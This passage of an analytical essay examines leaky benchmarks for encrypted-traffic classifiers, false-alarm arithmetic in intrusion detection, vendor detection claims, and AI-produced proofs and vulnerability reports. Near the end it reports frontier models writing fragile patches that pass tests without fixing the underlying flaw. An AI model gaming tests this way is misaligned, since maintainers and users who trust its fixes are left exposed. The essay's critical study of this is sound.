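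Jorgensen and colleagues checked this more directly by training a model on VNAT's laboratory traffic and testing it on a company network. It recognised one streaming and one voice application with high accuracy. It failed to recognise two new file-transfer applications, but correctly gave those answers low confidence. The model also flagged 77% of examples from Zoom, a type of application absent from the training data, as unfamiliar. Flagging unfamiliar traffic matters on a real network, where much of the traffic belongs to none of the classes in a benchmark. A classifier that can't do this must assign every unknown flow to a known application, and an ordinary test score does not include these errors.

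### How language-model benchmarks compare

Researchers in other fields also draw broad conclusions from narrow tests. Raji, Bender and colleagues (2021) argued in *AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* that influential image and language benchmarks cannot measure general ability in the way researchers often assume. Any dataset is a limited collection that particular people assembled for particular purposes, so a high score on it is not evidence of "language understanding" as a whole.

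Bean and colleagues examined how well the makers of language-model benchmarks deal with this problem. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences, most of them published between 2018 and 2024, and 29 experts reviewed the 445 that introduced a suitable benchmark. Almost all had a weakness in how they defined the ability, chose the tasks, scored the results or drew conclusions.

- 78% defined the ability they meant to measure, but almost half of these definitions were contested.
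- 43% reused data from earlier benchmarks for at least some of their questions.
- Fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks.
- 16% used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare models.
- 53% presented evidence that the benchmark measured what it was meant to.

The percentages are approximate because many of the questions required judgement. When two reviewers assessed the same paper, their agreement averaged 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. A language model did part of the initial screening and will have missed some relevant papers.

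Bean and colleagues note that some mathematics benchmarks take their questions from an exam that students sit without calculators. The examiners therefore chose convenient numbers, and a model's score does not predict how it handles larger ones. ISCX-VPN similarly reflects what was practical to record in a laboratory. Asadi and colleagues' text-only model, which beat radiologists on a chest X-ray benchmark, is an example of the triviality problem.

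Traffic classification has a clearer target than language-model benchmarking. Researchers disagree about what "reasoning" is, so they cannot easily check whether a benchmark measures it. A computer can log which program opened each network connection, and MIRAGE and a few other traffic datasets record this. Traffic researchers can therefore achieve higher construct validity than most makers of language-model benchmarks, provided they specify whether they want to identify the program, the server or the website visit.

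### Whether a flawed benchmark can still rank models

A defender of the old benchmarks could accept all these criticisms and still use the scores to choose between models. If a flaw raises every score by about the same amount, the best model will still come first.

We can check this using Zhao and colleagues' results under the two splits. The table ranks the fully trained models by accuracy on single packets. ET-BERT and NetMamba tied for second place on the websites under the per-packet split.

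| Model | Websites, per-packet | Websites, per-flow | Applications, per-packet | Applications, per-flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| YaTC | 1 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| NetMamba | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 |
| ET-BERT | 2 | 6 | 3 | 2 |
| Pcap-Encoder | 4 | 1 | 5 | 1 |
| TrafficFormer | 5 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| netFound | 6 | 4 | 6 | 6 |

Six models form 15 pairs. On the websites, nine of the 14 pairs that were not tied changed order between the splits, and on the applications, seven of 15 did. Using the per-packet results to pick the better of two models would have been barely more accurate than a coin toss on the applications and less accurate than one on the websites.

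Some of these reversals involve Pcap-Encoder, whose input, unlike the others', includes IP addresses. When Pcap-Encoder is excluded, six of nine pairs changed order on the websites but only three of ten on the applications. Those three pairs were all among YaTC, NetMamba and ET-BERT, whose per-packet scores were within two points of one another. The defence is therefore stronger for the applications, provided that readers give little weight to small differences.

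With frozen encoders, the models ranked in the same order under both splits and on both tasks: Pcap-Encoder, TrafficFormer, YaTC, ET-BERT, NetMamba and netFound. Accuracy was lower under the per-flow split. The order probably held because models with frozen encoders can make much less use of the leak, which seems to distort the ranking mainly when some models exploit it better than others.

Huang and Yang's experiment also gives the defence some support. XGBoost beat YaTC, and YaTC beat ET-BERT, on both the filtered and the full test, whichever training data they used. But the filtered test was a poor guide to choosing training data for XGBoost, because the version trained on filtered flows scored highest on that test and lowest on the full one. For YaTC and ET-BERT, the version trained on filtered flows scored highest on both tests.

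These comparisons don't show whether the old benchmarks rank models correctly. Zhao and colleagues balanced the training classes only for the per-flow split, so some models may have changed rank because they perform better with less data. The per-flow ranking is not necessarily correct either, since netFound moved from fourth place to first when the same models classified whole flows from the websites.

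A better test would compare the benchmark's ranking with rankings on labelled traffic from several real networks, recorded later and not used for training. Researchers would need to train each model several times, because a difference smaller than the variation between runs doesn't show which model is better. They would also need more than six models, including some that can exploit the leak and some that cannot. If the models kept their order across the networks, the benchmark would be useful for choosing between them, but the operator would still need the scores from the real networks to know whether the top model was good enough to use.

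## Why the flawed results passed peer review

Reviewers accepted a series of papers with these faults, although they could have questioned a near-perfect score on encrypted packets even without labelled traffic from several real networks. Most of the reviews are confidential, so any explanation has to rely on where the papers appeared, what they left out and what later researchers copied from them.

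### Who published the models and who criticised them

| Date | Work | Venue | Field | Type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July 2017 | Wei Wang and colleagues' VPN detector | IEEE ISI | Security informatics | Model |
| April 2022 | ET-BERT | The Web Conference | Web research | Model |
| November 2022 | Jacobs and colleagues' Trustee study | ACM CCS | Security | Criticism |
| February 2023 | YaTC | AAAI | Artificial intelligence | Model |
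| October 2024 | NetMamba | IEEE ICNP | Networking | Model |
| January 2025 | Willinger and colleagues | ACM SIGCOMM's newsletter | Networking | Criticism |
| May 2025 | TrafficFormer | IEEE S&P | Security | Model |
| May 2025 | Wickramasinghe and colleagues | IEEE S&P | Security | Criticism |
| September 2025 | Zhao and colleagues | ACM SIGCOMM | Networking | Criticism |

The models appeared in every field on the list, but the criticism came only from security and networking researchers. In May 2025, the security conference IEEE S&P featured both TrafficFormer and the survey by Wickramasinghe and colleagues. Zhao and colleagues later listed TrafficFormer among the models tested with a per-packet split.

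The reviewers of ET-BERT could not have known about the Trustee study, which appeared seven months later, and the reviewers of YaTC had little chance to learn of it. The reviewers of NetMamba and TrafficFormer could have read it, but its main example for VPN traffic was a detector that could recognise the file format. That example would not have alerted them that packets from the same flow were in both the training and test data.

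The early criticism also did little to harm the older models' standing. Willinger and colleagues report that by the end of 2024, the 2017 VPN detector had 953 citations on Google Scholar, ET-BERT had 221 and YaTC had 32. Some of these citations may be critical, so the counts measure how well known the models were, not how many researchers trusted them.

### Details that the papers left out

Reviewers usually judge a paper by its text, and some of the problems were not in the text. Zhao and colleagues found that ET-BERT's code discards every packet shorter than 80 bytes, which the paper doesn't mention. A TCP packet that only acknowledges received data is usually shorter than that, so the filter removes a common kind of packet that contains no payload. Zhao and colleagues object to such filtering because it changes the task, but it is unclear how much this filter affected ET-BERT's score.

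Zhao and colleagues found other gaps in reporting. The NetMamba paper does not report the thresholds used to drop rare classes and cap the size of common ones. The ET-BERT paper describes website recordings that include the server name, but the public version of the dataset lacks it, and Zhao's team could not establish which version had produced the published score. If that version included the name, the task was much easier than it seemed.

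These well-documented omissions cannot explain how the per-packet split passed peer review. The ET-BERT paper made clear that one version of the model classified single packets, so a reviewer could have asked whether packets from the same flow were in both the training and test sets.

### Inherited datasets and methods

The best-documented explanation is that researchers reused the input sizes and datasets of earlier papers. In the survey by Wickramasinghe and colleagues, at least 11 studies from 2017 to 2022 limited the model's input to 784 bytes, as the 2017 VPN detector did. That number probably comes from image recognition rather than from any property of network traffic, since images in MNIST, a popular collection of handwritten digits, are 28 × 28 pixels, or 784 in total. At least 13 studies in the survey used the ISCX-VPN dataset.

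Later models inherited parts of ET-BERT in the same way. According to Zhao and colleagues, TrafficFormer and another model, PTU, adapted ET-BERT's pre-training tasks and also used a per-packet split. *MIETT* (Chen, Han and colleagues, AAAI 2025) presented a model that divides traffic into the same byte pairs as ET-BERT and starts from ET-BERT's trained weights. These weights stayed fixed while the parts that relate packets to one another were pre-trained. When *MIETT* was presented, Zhao and colleagues had not yet published their finding that ET-BERT scored almost as well from random weights.

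Reusing datasets is reasonable because a new model needs to be compared with older ones on the same data. In this field, however, reuse spread the datasets' faults, and the scores were still not comparable because each group filtered the recordings differently. Reviewers may have stopped questioning a method once several accepted papers had used it, but this is conjecture.

### Rewards for a higher score

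Papers on new models usually present a record score as a main result. Lin and colleagues list state-of-the-art performance on five tasks among their contributions, and Chen and colleagues claim the same on five datasets.

A leak makes this incentive worse, because researchers who avoid it report lower scores than those who don't. Suppose a team had tested a packet classifier on the 120 websites in 2023 and kept each flow entirely in either the training set or the test set. It might have reported about the 28% that Zhao and colleagues later measured for ET-BERT, next to ET-BERT's published 97%. A reviewer comparing the two would probably have concluded that the new model was much worse. The team could have re-tested ET-BERT under the stricter split, but then it would have had to persuade reviewers that a well-known result was wrong before they would consider the team's own.

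The claims of record scores and the advantage that the leak gives are both documented. Nobody has shown that reviewers accepted these papers because of their scores, or that they rejected more careful ones. Willinger and colleagues blame a research culture that rewards showing that a model works more than explaining why it works, but they base this on flawed published papers, not on reviewers' decisions.

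### Reviewers' expertise

Another explanation is that the reviewers understood machine learning but not networks. This fits ET-BERT, which appeared at a web conference, and YaTC, which appeared at an artificial intelligence conference. A reviewer without networking experience might not know how much sequence numbers reveal or that an encrypted payload should reveal little.

Reviewers' lack of networking expertise does not explain most of the other cases. Of the eight papers that Willinger and colleagues criticised, six appeared at security or networking venues, including CCS, NDSS and SIGCOMM, which are among the most selective in those fields. NetMamba and TrafficFormer also passed reviewers who should have known how TCP works.

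Expertise in machine learning should have helped too. Sharma and colleagues point out that researchers in other areas routinely keep related observations together when they split their data. To spot the leak, a reviewer had to know this rule and also recognize that sequence numbers tie packets to their flow. Perhaps few reviewers made the connection, but without their reports this is a guess.

### Little credit for negative results

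If journals and conferences prefer new methods to failed re-tests, researchers have less reason to check published results. Some indirect evidence supports this explanation. All three peer-reviewed critiques in the table also introduced something new: the Trustee tool, the CipherSpectrum dataset and the Pcap-Encoder model. Willinger and colleagues, who mostly summarised earlier findings and argued for reform, published their article as an editorial note without peer review.

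One innocent explanation for this pattern is that the critics may have needed new tools and data for their tests. Three leading conferences accepted their work, which suggests that a strong critique could get published. Evidence is missing on re-tests that researchers never wrote up or could not publish.

### Whether practice changed after 2025

Papers from 2026 show that some researchers adopted stricter methods and others seem not to have heard of the criticism.

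*NetCoFi* follows Zhao and colleagues most closely. Its developers used the same two tasks, the 16 applications and the 120 websites, and kept flows whole for both packet and flow classification. They balanced only the training and validation data and left the test data in their natural proportions. Under these conditions, they report gains in macro F1 of 3.3 points on packets and 4.6 on flows, well below the ten-point lead that ET-BERT reported on the websites in 2022.

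*FlowCLIP* (2026) discusses the fall in scores when flows stay whole and warns that even a random split of flows can put nearly identical examples in both sets. *Traffic-CBM* (2026) reports results on the older datasets and on CipherSpectrum, and removes label-revealing metadata for every model it compares. It also excludes flows of fewer than three packets, a kind of filter that Zhao and colleagues advise against.

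He, Fu and Zhang (2026) largely followed earlier practice in *TrafficMoE*. Their model processes headers and payloads separately, and they tested it on six older datasets, including ISCX-VPN, USTC-TFC and CSTNET-TLS1.3. They classified whole flows, which rules out a per-packet split. But they don't describe how they split the flows, except to say that all the datasets come from "disjoint traffic sources" to prevent leakage. That claim is doubtful, because they used ISCX-VPN for both pre-training and the final task. They pre-trained on the non-VPN recordings and may have used only the VPN recordings for the final task. In that case no flow appeared in both stages, but all the recordings still came from one laboratory.

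| Work | Date | Approach to splitting | Link to the critiques |
|---|---|---|---|
| He and colleagues | March 2026 | Whole flows, method not described | None |
| *FlowCLIP* | June 2026 | Warns about packet splits and random flow splits | Cites one |
| *Traffic-CBM* | June 2026 | 8:1:1, metadata removed | Uses a dataset from one |
| *NetCoFi* | October 2026 | Flows kept whole | Uses the tasks and split from one |
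| Sharma and colleagues | November 2026 | Compares several splits | None |

*TrafficMoE* cites none of the critiques among its 40 references, and Sharma and colleagues cite none among their 12. The omission by Sharma and colleagues is more surprising, because they were also criticising how researchers split traffic data. They seem to have reached similar conclusions independently. Five papers are too few to estimate how many researchers changed their methods.

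*TrafficMoE* also has a fault that a reader can find from its tables alone. He and colleagues state that they report weighted scores, which count each class in proportion to its size. If class c has n_c examples, of which the model recognises t_c, and there are N examples in total, weighted recall is

Σ (n_c / N) × (t_c / n_c) = Σ t_c / N

*TrafficMoE* calculates recall in a way that makes it equal to accuracy, and the two match on all six datasets. For every older model, recall differs from accuracy on five of the datasets, so those scores must be averages of another kind, probably macro averages, which are usually lower when class sizes are unequal. The F1 comparison is therefore unfair. On the VPN applications, *TrafficMoE* leads the best older model, FlowletFormer, by 11.6 points in F1 but only 3.9 points in accuracy.

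### Remedies and the evidence for them

Many security conferences invite authors to submit their code and data for artefact evaluation, in which a committee checks whether they work. This check would not have exposed ET-BERT's main fault, because Zhao and colleagues could reproduce its score with a per-packet split. All nine models that Willinger and colleagues rejected were also reproducible.

Such committees may still make later re-tests easier. *Get in Researchers; We're Measuring Reproducibility* (Olszewski et al., 2023), which Willinger and colleagues cite, is the main measurement of this. It covered nearly 750 machine-learning papers from the four leading security conferences between 2013 and 2022. Artefacts that had passed a committee worked more often than others, though this may partly reflect which authors chose to take part. Introducing committees made no statistically significant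 difference to how many papers made artefacts available.

REFORMS, which Kapoor, Narayanan and 17 other researchers published in 2024, is a checklist of 32 questions for scientists who use machine learning. Several concern leakage, including whether training and test data contain duplicates or related examples. An accurate answer would have revealed the per-packet split. But authors who do not recognise a leak will report that there is none. *TrafficMoE* gives such an assurance without the method, so readers learn little from it. REFORMS reflects the consensus of its authors, who did not test whether it prevents errors.

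**Reporting guidelines.** TRIPOD+AI, also from 2024, lists 27 items that researchers should report about a clinical prediction model. A similar guideline for traffic research could have required the YaTC paper to describe its split, which Zhao and colleagues could not determine, but it would not have required the split to be a good one.

The original TRIPOD guideline of 2015 does not appear to have improved reporting much at first. Zamanipoor Najafabadi and colleagues (2020) compared 70 papers published in leading medical journals before and after its release. The papers reported an average of 74% of the recommended items before and 76% after, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The later papers appeared within about two years of the guideline, so a slower effect is still possible.

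**Required baselines.** The case for requiring a simple classifier in every comparison is stronger, although nobody has tested such a requirement. AppScanner, a method from 2016, feeds summary statistics of packet sizes to a random forest. He and colleagues found it more accurate than ET-BERT on two of six datasets, by 90.8% to 81.2% on Tor traffic and by 86.8% to 84.7% on VPN services. On two others, it was within 0.2 percentage points of ET-BERT.

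A baseline protects against exaggerated claims about a model better than it protects against a faulty test. Sharma and colleagues tested AppScanner as a baseline on their 5G recordings. With a random split of flows, it had a macro F1 of 99.6%, slightly above their own neural network. A reviewer who saw this would have known that the network's score was no evidence for its design. But the reviewer might also have concluded that the task was easy, whereas AppScanner fell to 64.0% when each recording was entirely in the training set or the test set.

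Their proposed test of single identifiers fills part of this gap. It takes seconds, and they want researchers to publish its results alongside the model's. On traffic from the national research network, the server name alone predicted the category with a macro F1 of 96.7%. The dataset's creators had derived the labels from the server name, so a high score would mean only that a model had learned to reproduce their labeling rule.

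Willinger and colleagues want reviewers to reject any paper that only reports a trained model's scores, and to require authors to show that their model does not rely on shortcuts, memorisation or chance correlations. They expect the objection that this asks too much of authors, and reply that reviewers already have more weak papers than they can handle.

The proposal gives the work to authors, who know their data better than reviewers do. But it is hard to prove that a model uses no shortcut. Willinger and colleagues recommend Trustee for this, but its decision tree for the VPN detector was misleading. A rule that requires specific tests, such as keeping flows whole, would be easier to apply, but researchers could follow it and still overlook other leaks.

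Reviewers can also check some claims by arithmetic, as with the averages in *TrafficMoE*. Sharma and colleagues give another example. Researchers often train two models several times and compare the paired results with a Wilcoxon signed-rank test. With n pairs, the two-sided test cannot produce a p-value below 2^−(n−1). For five pairs the minimum is 0.0625, so no difference, however large, can reach the usual threshold of 0.05. Critics' own papers need the same checks, since Sharma and colleagues give their model's score under a split by time as 43.3% in one place and 39.1% in another.

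### The view that the field corrected itself

Peer review at a conference is a brief check by a few people, and science relies on later researchers to find what reviewers miss. On this view, the episode was a success. Critics published the main re-test of ET-BERT three and a half years after the model's preprint, and the main re-test of NetMamba less than a year after the model's conference. Some of the people who built the models also helped study such flaws. Beltiukov and Gupta worked on both netFound and the Trustee study, and Wang and colleagues worked on NetMamba before they built a tool for finding shortcuts.

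Public code and data made much of this possible. Zhao and colleagues downloaded the trained models from their developers' repositories and found the 80-byte filter by reading the code. They also released their own code and datasets. A year later, *NetCoFi* reported results on the same tasks.

But ET-BERT's developers had not released all the traffic they used for pre-training, which is partly why Sharma and colleagues did not test the model. Corrections also came more slowly than new papers. The VPN detector was five years old when Jacobs and colleagues published their analysis, and researchers had built several models on ET-BERT before anyone showed that its scores depended on how the data was split.

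The known corrections are also a biased sample. Willinger and colleagues examined only papers whose results they could reproduce, and Zhao and colleagues tested only models they could download. A paper with the same faults but no public code would be much harder to refute, so its claims may remain unchallenged. Releasing ET-BERT, YaTC and NetMamba publicly exposed them to criticism, but their papers were not necessarily worse than those nobody could check.

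## How far to trust claims that AI can defend networks

Companies that sell network security products rarely publish their models or data, so outsiders usually cannot re-test them as Zhao and colleagues re-tested ET-BERT. A buyer often has little more to judge by than a claimed detection rate. The re-tests give good reason to doubt such a figure if it was measured on a random part of one dataset, but they do not show that AI is useless for defence. Claims about defensive AI deserve much less trust when they are averages over traffic that only the company has seen than when outsiders can check each result.

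### What a 99% detection rate means on a real network

Suppose a company network carries a million flows a day, 100 of them malicious. A detector flags 99% of the malicious flows and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. Each day it raises 99 correct alerts and 9,999 false ones, so about 1% of its alerts are correct.

In general, if d is the detection rate, f the false-alarm rate and π the share of flows that are malicious (the base rate), then

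precision = dπ / (dπ + f(1 − π))

When attacks are this rare, the false-alarm rate (f) matters far more than the detection rate (d). Raising the detection rate to 100% would add one correct alert a day, while cutting the false-alarm rate to 0.1% would remove about 9,000 false ones. The table keeps the detection rate at 99%.

| False-alarm rate | False alerts a day | Share of alerts that are right |
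|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 100 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 9% |
| 1% | 9,999 | 1% |
| 5% | 49,995 | 0.2% |

An ordinary benchmark can hide this problem. If half of the test flows were malicious, the precision and F1 score of the detector with a 1% false-alarm rate would both be 99%. Its accuracy on the company network would also be 99%, but a detector that never raised an alert would be 99.99% accurate there.

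So far the example assumes that the false-alarm rate from the benchmark holds on the company network. A shortcut can make the benchmark rate too low. Suppose all the harmless flows in the benchmark came from a few office computers, and the model learned to recognise those computers. The company has different computers, and the false-alarm rate there is 5% instead of 1%. The detector then raises 49,995 false alerts a day. If an analyst needs five minutes for each alert, the daily work grows from about 840 hours to about 4,170.

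A shortcut can also inflate the detection rate, which is harder to notice. If the detector found only half of the attacks on the company network, the analysts would see 50 correct alerts a day instead of 99, mixed in with tens of thousands of false ones. Their queue would contain no sign of the other 50 attacks.

Even if a detector has not learned a shortcut, a small test set cannot establish that its false-alarm rate is very low. A detector that raises no false alarms on 3,000 harmless flows could still have a true rate of about 0.1%, the upper limit at 95% confidence. Showing that the rate is below 0.01% takes about 30,000 harmless flows with no false alarms. These figures hold only if the flows are independent, and many traffic datasets consist largely of near-copies.

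Stefan Axelsson made this argument in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000). In his example, attacks were even rarer, and he concluded that a useful detector would need a false-alarm rate below 1 in 100,000.

Operators can improve on these figures by grouping alerts by machine or passing flagged flows to a second detector. If the second detector also had a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, and its errors were independent of the first one's, it would leave 98 correct alerts and 100 false ones. But two detectors trained on the same benchmark may have learned the same shortcut. They would then tend to flag the same harmless flows, and the second would remove few of the false alerts.

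### Sommer and Paxson's objections

The burden of false alarms is one of several objections that Robin Sommer and Vern Paxson raised in *Outside the Closed World* (2010). They asked why researchers had published so many intrusion detectors based on machine learning while network operators used hardly any. Their main concern was anomaly detection, in which a model learns what normal traffic looks like and flags anything different. They argued that machine learning is better at recognising things that resemble its training examples than at finding anything new. An anomaly detector would need examples of everything normal, which no training set contains.

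They gave five reasons why intrusion detection is harder than tasks where machine learning had succeeded:

- Errors are expensive. An online shop loses little by recommending the wrong book, but each false alarm takes up an analyst's time and a missed attack can do serious damage.
- Realistic training data are scarce.
- An anomaly detector can report that traffic is unusual, but an operator needs to know whether it is an attack.
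- Normal traffic varies enormously, even within one network.
- Sound evaluation is difficult, partly because attackers adapt to the detector.

Researchers have made progress on some of these problems. Training a classifier on labelled malware avoids the need to define everything normal, although the classifier may miss new kinds of attack. Some datasets, such as MIRAGE, now have reliable labels. Researchers have also built tools to explain a model's decisions, but the explanations can be misleading, as Trustee's was for the VPN detector.

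Variation in traffic remains a problem, as Zhao and colleagues' VPN classifier showed when it failed on later recordings. Evaluation has improved in that researchers now know which splits to avoid, though some still use them. Errors are as serious as before, because a better model does not make attacks more common.

Sommer and Paxson advised researchers to choose a narrow task and to find out both how often a detector works and why. Following the second piece of advice would have exposed much of what went wrong with encrypted traffic classifiers. Sommer and Paxson did not conclude that operators should give up on machine learning.

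### Cisco's claim to find malware in encrypted traffic

Cisco, a maker of network equipment, announced Encrypted Traffic Analytics in 2017 as a way to find malware without decrypting traffic. According to SiliconANGLE (2018), the product first inspects the unencrypted packets that open a connection for obvious warning signs, such as a blacklisted address. It then uses machine learning to look for suspicious patterns in packet lengths and timing.

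Cisco's product uses packet lengths and timing, which are legitimate signals, so ET-BERT's failures are not evidence against it. But some of the product's detections may not show that machine learning helps, since a simple list could catch a blacklisted address.

News coverage of the launch quoted Cisco's chief executive, Chuck Robbins, as saying that the product was "99 percent effective" and in trials with 75 customers. A post on the security mailing list Dailydave, *Encrypted Malware Traffic Detection == hilarious?*, objected that on a normal network that figure would mean a huge number of false positives, and that nobody had explained what it measured.

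The second objection is more important, because "99 percent effective" could describe a nearly unusable product or an extraordinarily good one. If it meant a 99% detection rate and a 1% false-alarm rate, the network in the example would have 9,999 false alerts a day. If it meant that 99% of alerts were right, there would be about one false alert a day.

Cisco later hired a testing company, Miercom, to support its claims. Cisco reported that the product had "as much as 36 percent faster rates of detection" and found all the threats within three hours. A Cisco page where customers could request the test report was titled *36% higher threat detection rates with Encrypted Traffic Analytics*, which is a different claim. Two systems that both find every threat have the same detection rate, even if one is faster. "As much as" also indicates that 36 percent was the best result rather than a typical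 one.

None of these figures is a false-alarm rate. Without one, finding 100% of threats is not impressive, because a detector that flagged everything would do the same. Miercom describes its assessment as independent. A test that the vendor commissioned can still be accurate, but a buyer needs to know who chose the malware, what ordinary traffic ran alongside it and what the product was compared with.

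Cisco also used the product on live networks, which avoids some of the problems of a laboratory dataset. It reported finding illicit cryptocurrency mining, Android Trojans and other items at three technology conferences in 2018 and 2019 and in other settings. The list of findings shows that the product found real threats, but not how many it missed or how often it was wrong. The list also includes Tor and BitTorrent, which Cisco classed as potentially unwanted applications but which many people use legitimately.

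Cisco's technical work was more cautious than its advertising. No Jitter, a trade publication, described training results in which Cisco compared models that used only basic flow statistics with models that also used packet lengths and details of the TLS handshake, which helps show what each kind of input contributes. The results also showed a clear trade-off between detecting more malware and raising more false alarms, which readers can't see from a single figure such as 99%.

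In *Machine Learning for Encrypted Malware Traffic Classification* (2017), Cisco researchers Blake Anderson and David McGrew blamed inaccurate labels and constantly changing traffic for the slow progress of machine learning in network security. They compared six algorithms on millions of TLS sessions collected over a year and found that the features mattered more than the algorithm. Linear regression with features suggested by experts beat a random forest with standard ones.

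Their data came from a commercial malware sandbox, an isolated system for running suspicious programs, and from two company networks. This carries the same risk as the COVID-19 datasets that took positive and negative images from different collections. A model could learn to recognise the sandbox's operating system or network connection instead of the malware. Using two company networks helps reveal whether a model depends on one of them but does not rule out a shortcut based on the sandbox.

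### Why a shortcut cannot fake a proof or a reproduced bug

Defenders also use AI to make software safer before anyone attacks it, and some of that work is much easier to verify. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with the company Theorem in which Anthropic's model Claude wrote security proofs for the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries.

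The project started from fuzz tests, which feed a library many generated inputs to see whether any cause a crash. Even if they all pass, an untested input could still fail. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports Claude's proofs that, for 239 of these tests, no input under 64 megabytes can cause a crash, a memory-safety error or a failed assertion. An assertion is a built-in check that stops the program when something is wrong. A program called Rocq checked the proofs.

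A shortcut is possible when a score comes from a sample, because a rule can hold in the sample and fail elsewhere. The proofs cover every input within their stated limits, so this failure can't occur within those limits. A proof is also valid as long as every step passes the checker, even if Claude found it by copying a familiar pattern without any insight into the program.

The same is true of a reproduced bug. If a model supplies an input that crashes a program, other people can run the program on that input and confirm the crash. The bug is real even if the model looked at that part of the code for a bad reason, such as an irrelevant comment. But with a traffic classifier, the reason for a correct answer matters a great deal, because people want to rely on its future answers, which they cannot check one by one.

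### How people can still overstate a proof

A proof shows only that a program meets its specification. Suppose someone wants to prove that a program sorts a list, and specifies that each number in the output must be at least as large as the one before. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, so the proof would pass the checker even though the program is useless. A full specification must also require the output to contain the same numbers as the input.

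Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as AI makes proofs easier to produce, writing the right specification becomes the harder part. They work for a verification company, so they have an interest in making this argument, but the sorting example shows that it is correct. In one of their examples, an Anthropic engineer had Claude translate a software toolkit into a formal language, which led to 16 sets of fixes. They accept that the bugs were real, but not that this kind of exercise shows the code is correct.

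The Anthropic proofs have similar limits. They apply to single-threaded programs on a model of a RISC-V processor running Linux, with a fixed amount of memory. They do not rule out other bugs, such as a library revealing a password without crashing. Claude also patched some of the bugs it found, and a proof about the patched code does not protect anyone who still runs the old version.

The 123 libraries are the successes from a larger set, since Anthropic is also publishing specifications for some targets that it could not prove. The figure is therefore not a success rate. Others can check the claim that Claude proved a particular property of a particular library, but the claim that AI can now verify most software is statistical and would need a fair sample of software.

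Proofs also depend on some material that has to be taken on trust. In *AlphaProof Code*, Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026) used Google DeepMind's AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the Signal messaging protocol. The agents produced about 6.5 million lines of machine-checked proof, which rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and descriptions of how the processor behaves. Nobody needs to read the proof, but an error in those 26,000 lines could make the result misleading, and they are still a lot for a person to review even though they are only 0.4% as long as the proof.

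The verification of SP1 Hypercube, a system for proving that a program ran correctly, is an example of this kind of gap. In October 2025, Succinct Labs announced a project to formally verify all the system's core components. Cody Gunton later found that the work established strong security properties for certain parts of the system. But the work had known limitations, and reviewers had recently discovered further gaps. Keles (2026) makes a similar complaint in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable* about the phrase "formally verified", which people use for very different guarantees.

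These problems resemble failures of construct validity in benchmarks. But they are much easier to find than a shortcut in a neural network, because a specification is written down and a critic can point to the missing condition.

### Flaws found, reported and fixed

Individual results from Project Glasswing, Anthropic's search for software flaws, are easy to check, but the totals are not. The company began the project in April 2026 to give selected organisations access to its strongest models. It also searches open-source software itself and keeps a public ledger of the findings.

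In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), the security company VulnCheck counted 37,966 reported findings in the ledger as of November 2. Of these, 7,349 were public and 217 were marked as fixed. In two months, the total had grown by almost 12,000 and the number of fixes by 15.

Poireault (2026), in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*, breaks down the public findings:

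| Status | Findings |
|---|---|
| Reported to the software's maintainers | 4,866 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |
| Fixed | 217 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |

The flaws fixed so far make up 0.6% of all findings, 3% of the public ones, and 4% of the public ones that are neither duplicates nor withdrawn. Poireault describes the 5,276 findings in this last group as validated, but they are only what remains after subtracting duplicates and withdrawals, so some may still turn out to be wrong.

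The number of fixes is also a poor measure of how many real flaws the models found, because a maintainer may need months to deal with a valid report. KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026), a German analysis of the same figures, points out that the ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. VulnCheck itself traced 442 entries in the public catalogue of software flaws to Anthropic, about twice the 217 fixes in the ledger. The ledger therefore fairly reflects slow progress in one public list, but not the whole project.

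Anthropic's own figures need care too. The ledger gives a true-positive rate of 94.2%, which is the share of assessed findings that were real, but people have assessed only a minority of the findings. In October, Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reported more than 29,000 candidate flaws, of which about 6,000 had been reviewed by hand. If reviewers started with the most convincing or most serious candidates, the rate for the rest could be lower.

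Evidence from curl, a widely used program for transferring data, suggests that the rate can be much lower. By early November, its maintainers had judged 25 of 34 reports. They rejected 19 and confirmed six, all of low severity. These figures do not refute the 94.2%, because curl is a single project and Anthropic had begun to send unverified reports to maintainers who asked for them. They do show that the 94.2% rate cannot safely be applied to every report a maintainer receives.

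A finding can also be real but less serious than the model rates it. In May, Anthropic described its scan of more than 1,000 open-source projects. Security firms had by then assessed 1,752 findings that the model rated high or critical, and had confirmed 90.6% as real flaws but only 62.4% as high or critical.

### Tests of language models on defenders' tasks

Anthropic reports that language models went from finding under 20% of the flaws in CyberGym, an academic benchmark, at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. To pass a CyberGym test, a model must produce an input that triggers a known flaw, and the benchmark runs the input to check that it works, so a model cannot pass by guessing a label from some artefact of the data. But because the flaws are already known, a model might have seen some of them in training, and the percentage could then exaggerate how well it finds new ones.

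Repairing a flaw is harder to score. In *Frontier Models’ Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (2026), Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the software company 1Password asked two models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8, to patch six serious and complex flaws. In some trials the models had one attempt. In others they could use a validator to improve the patch, or explore the code freely. The researchers also varied the instructions and gave the models information that was sometimes incomplete or wrong.

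A patch counted as successful only if it blocked every known way to exploit the flaw and did not wrongly change the program's behavior. Both models had a low success rate. Their patches often blocked only some of the known ways, and some subtly changed the program elsewhere. Others added a fragile check that passed the tests but did not fix the cause of the flaw.

That last kind of patch is a shortcut in the sense used for classifiers, and the strict definition of success controls for it well. The researchers also chose recent flaws, so the models are less likely to have seen the official patches in training. However, six difficult flaws are too few to show how often models can repair ordinary ones, and both companies have since released stronger models. This sample can't support the researchers' broad warning that highly automated patching is currently more likely to cause or hide problems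 than to fix known flaws.

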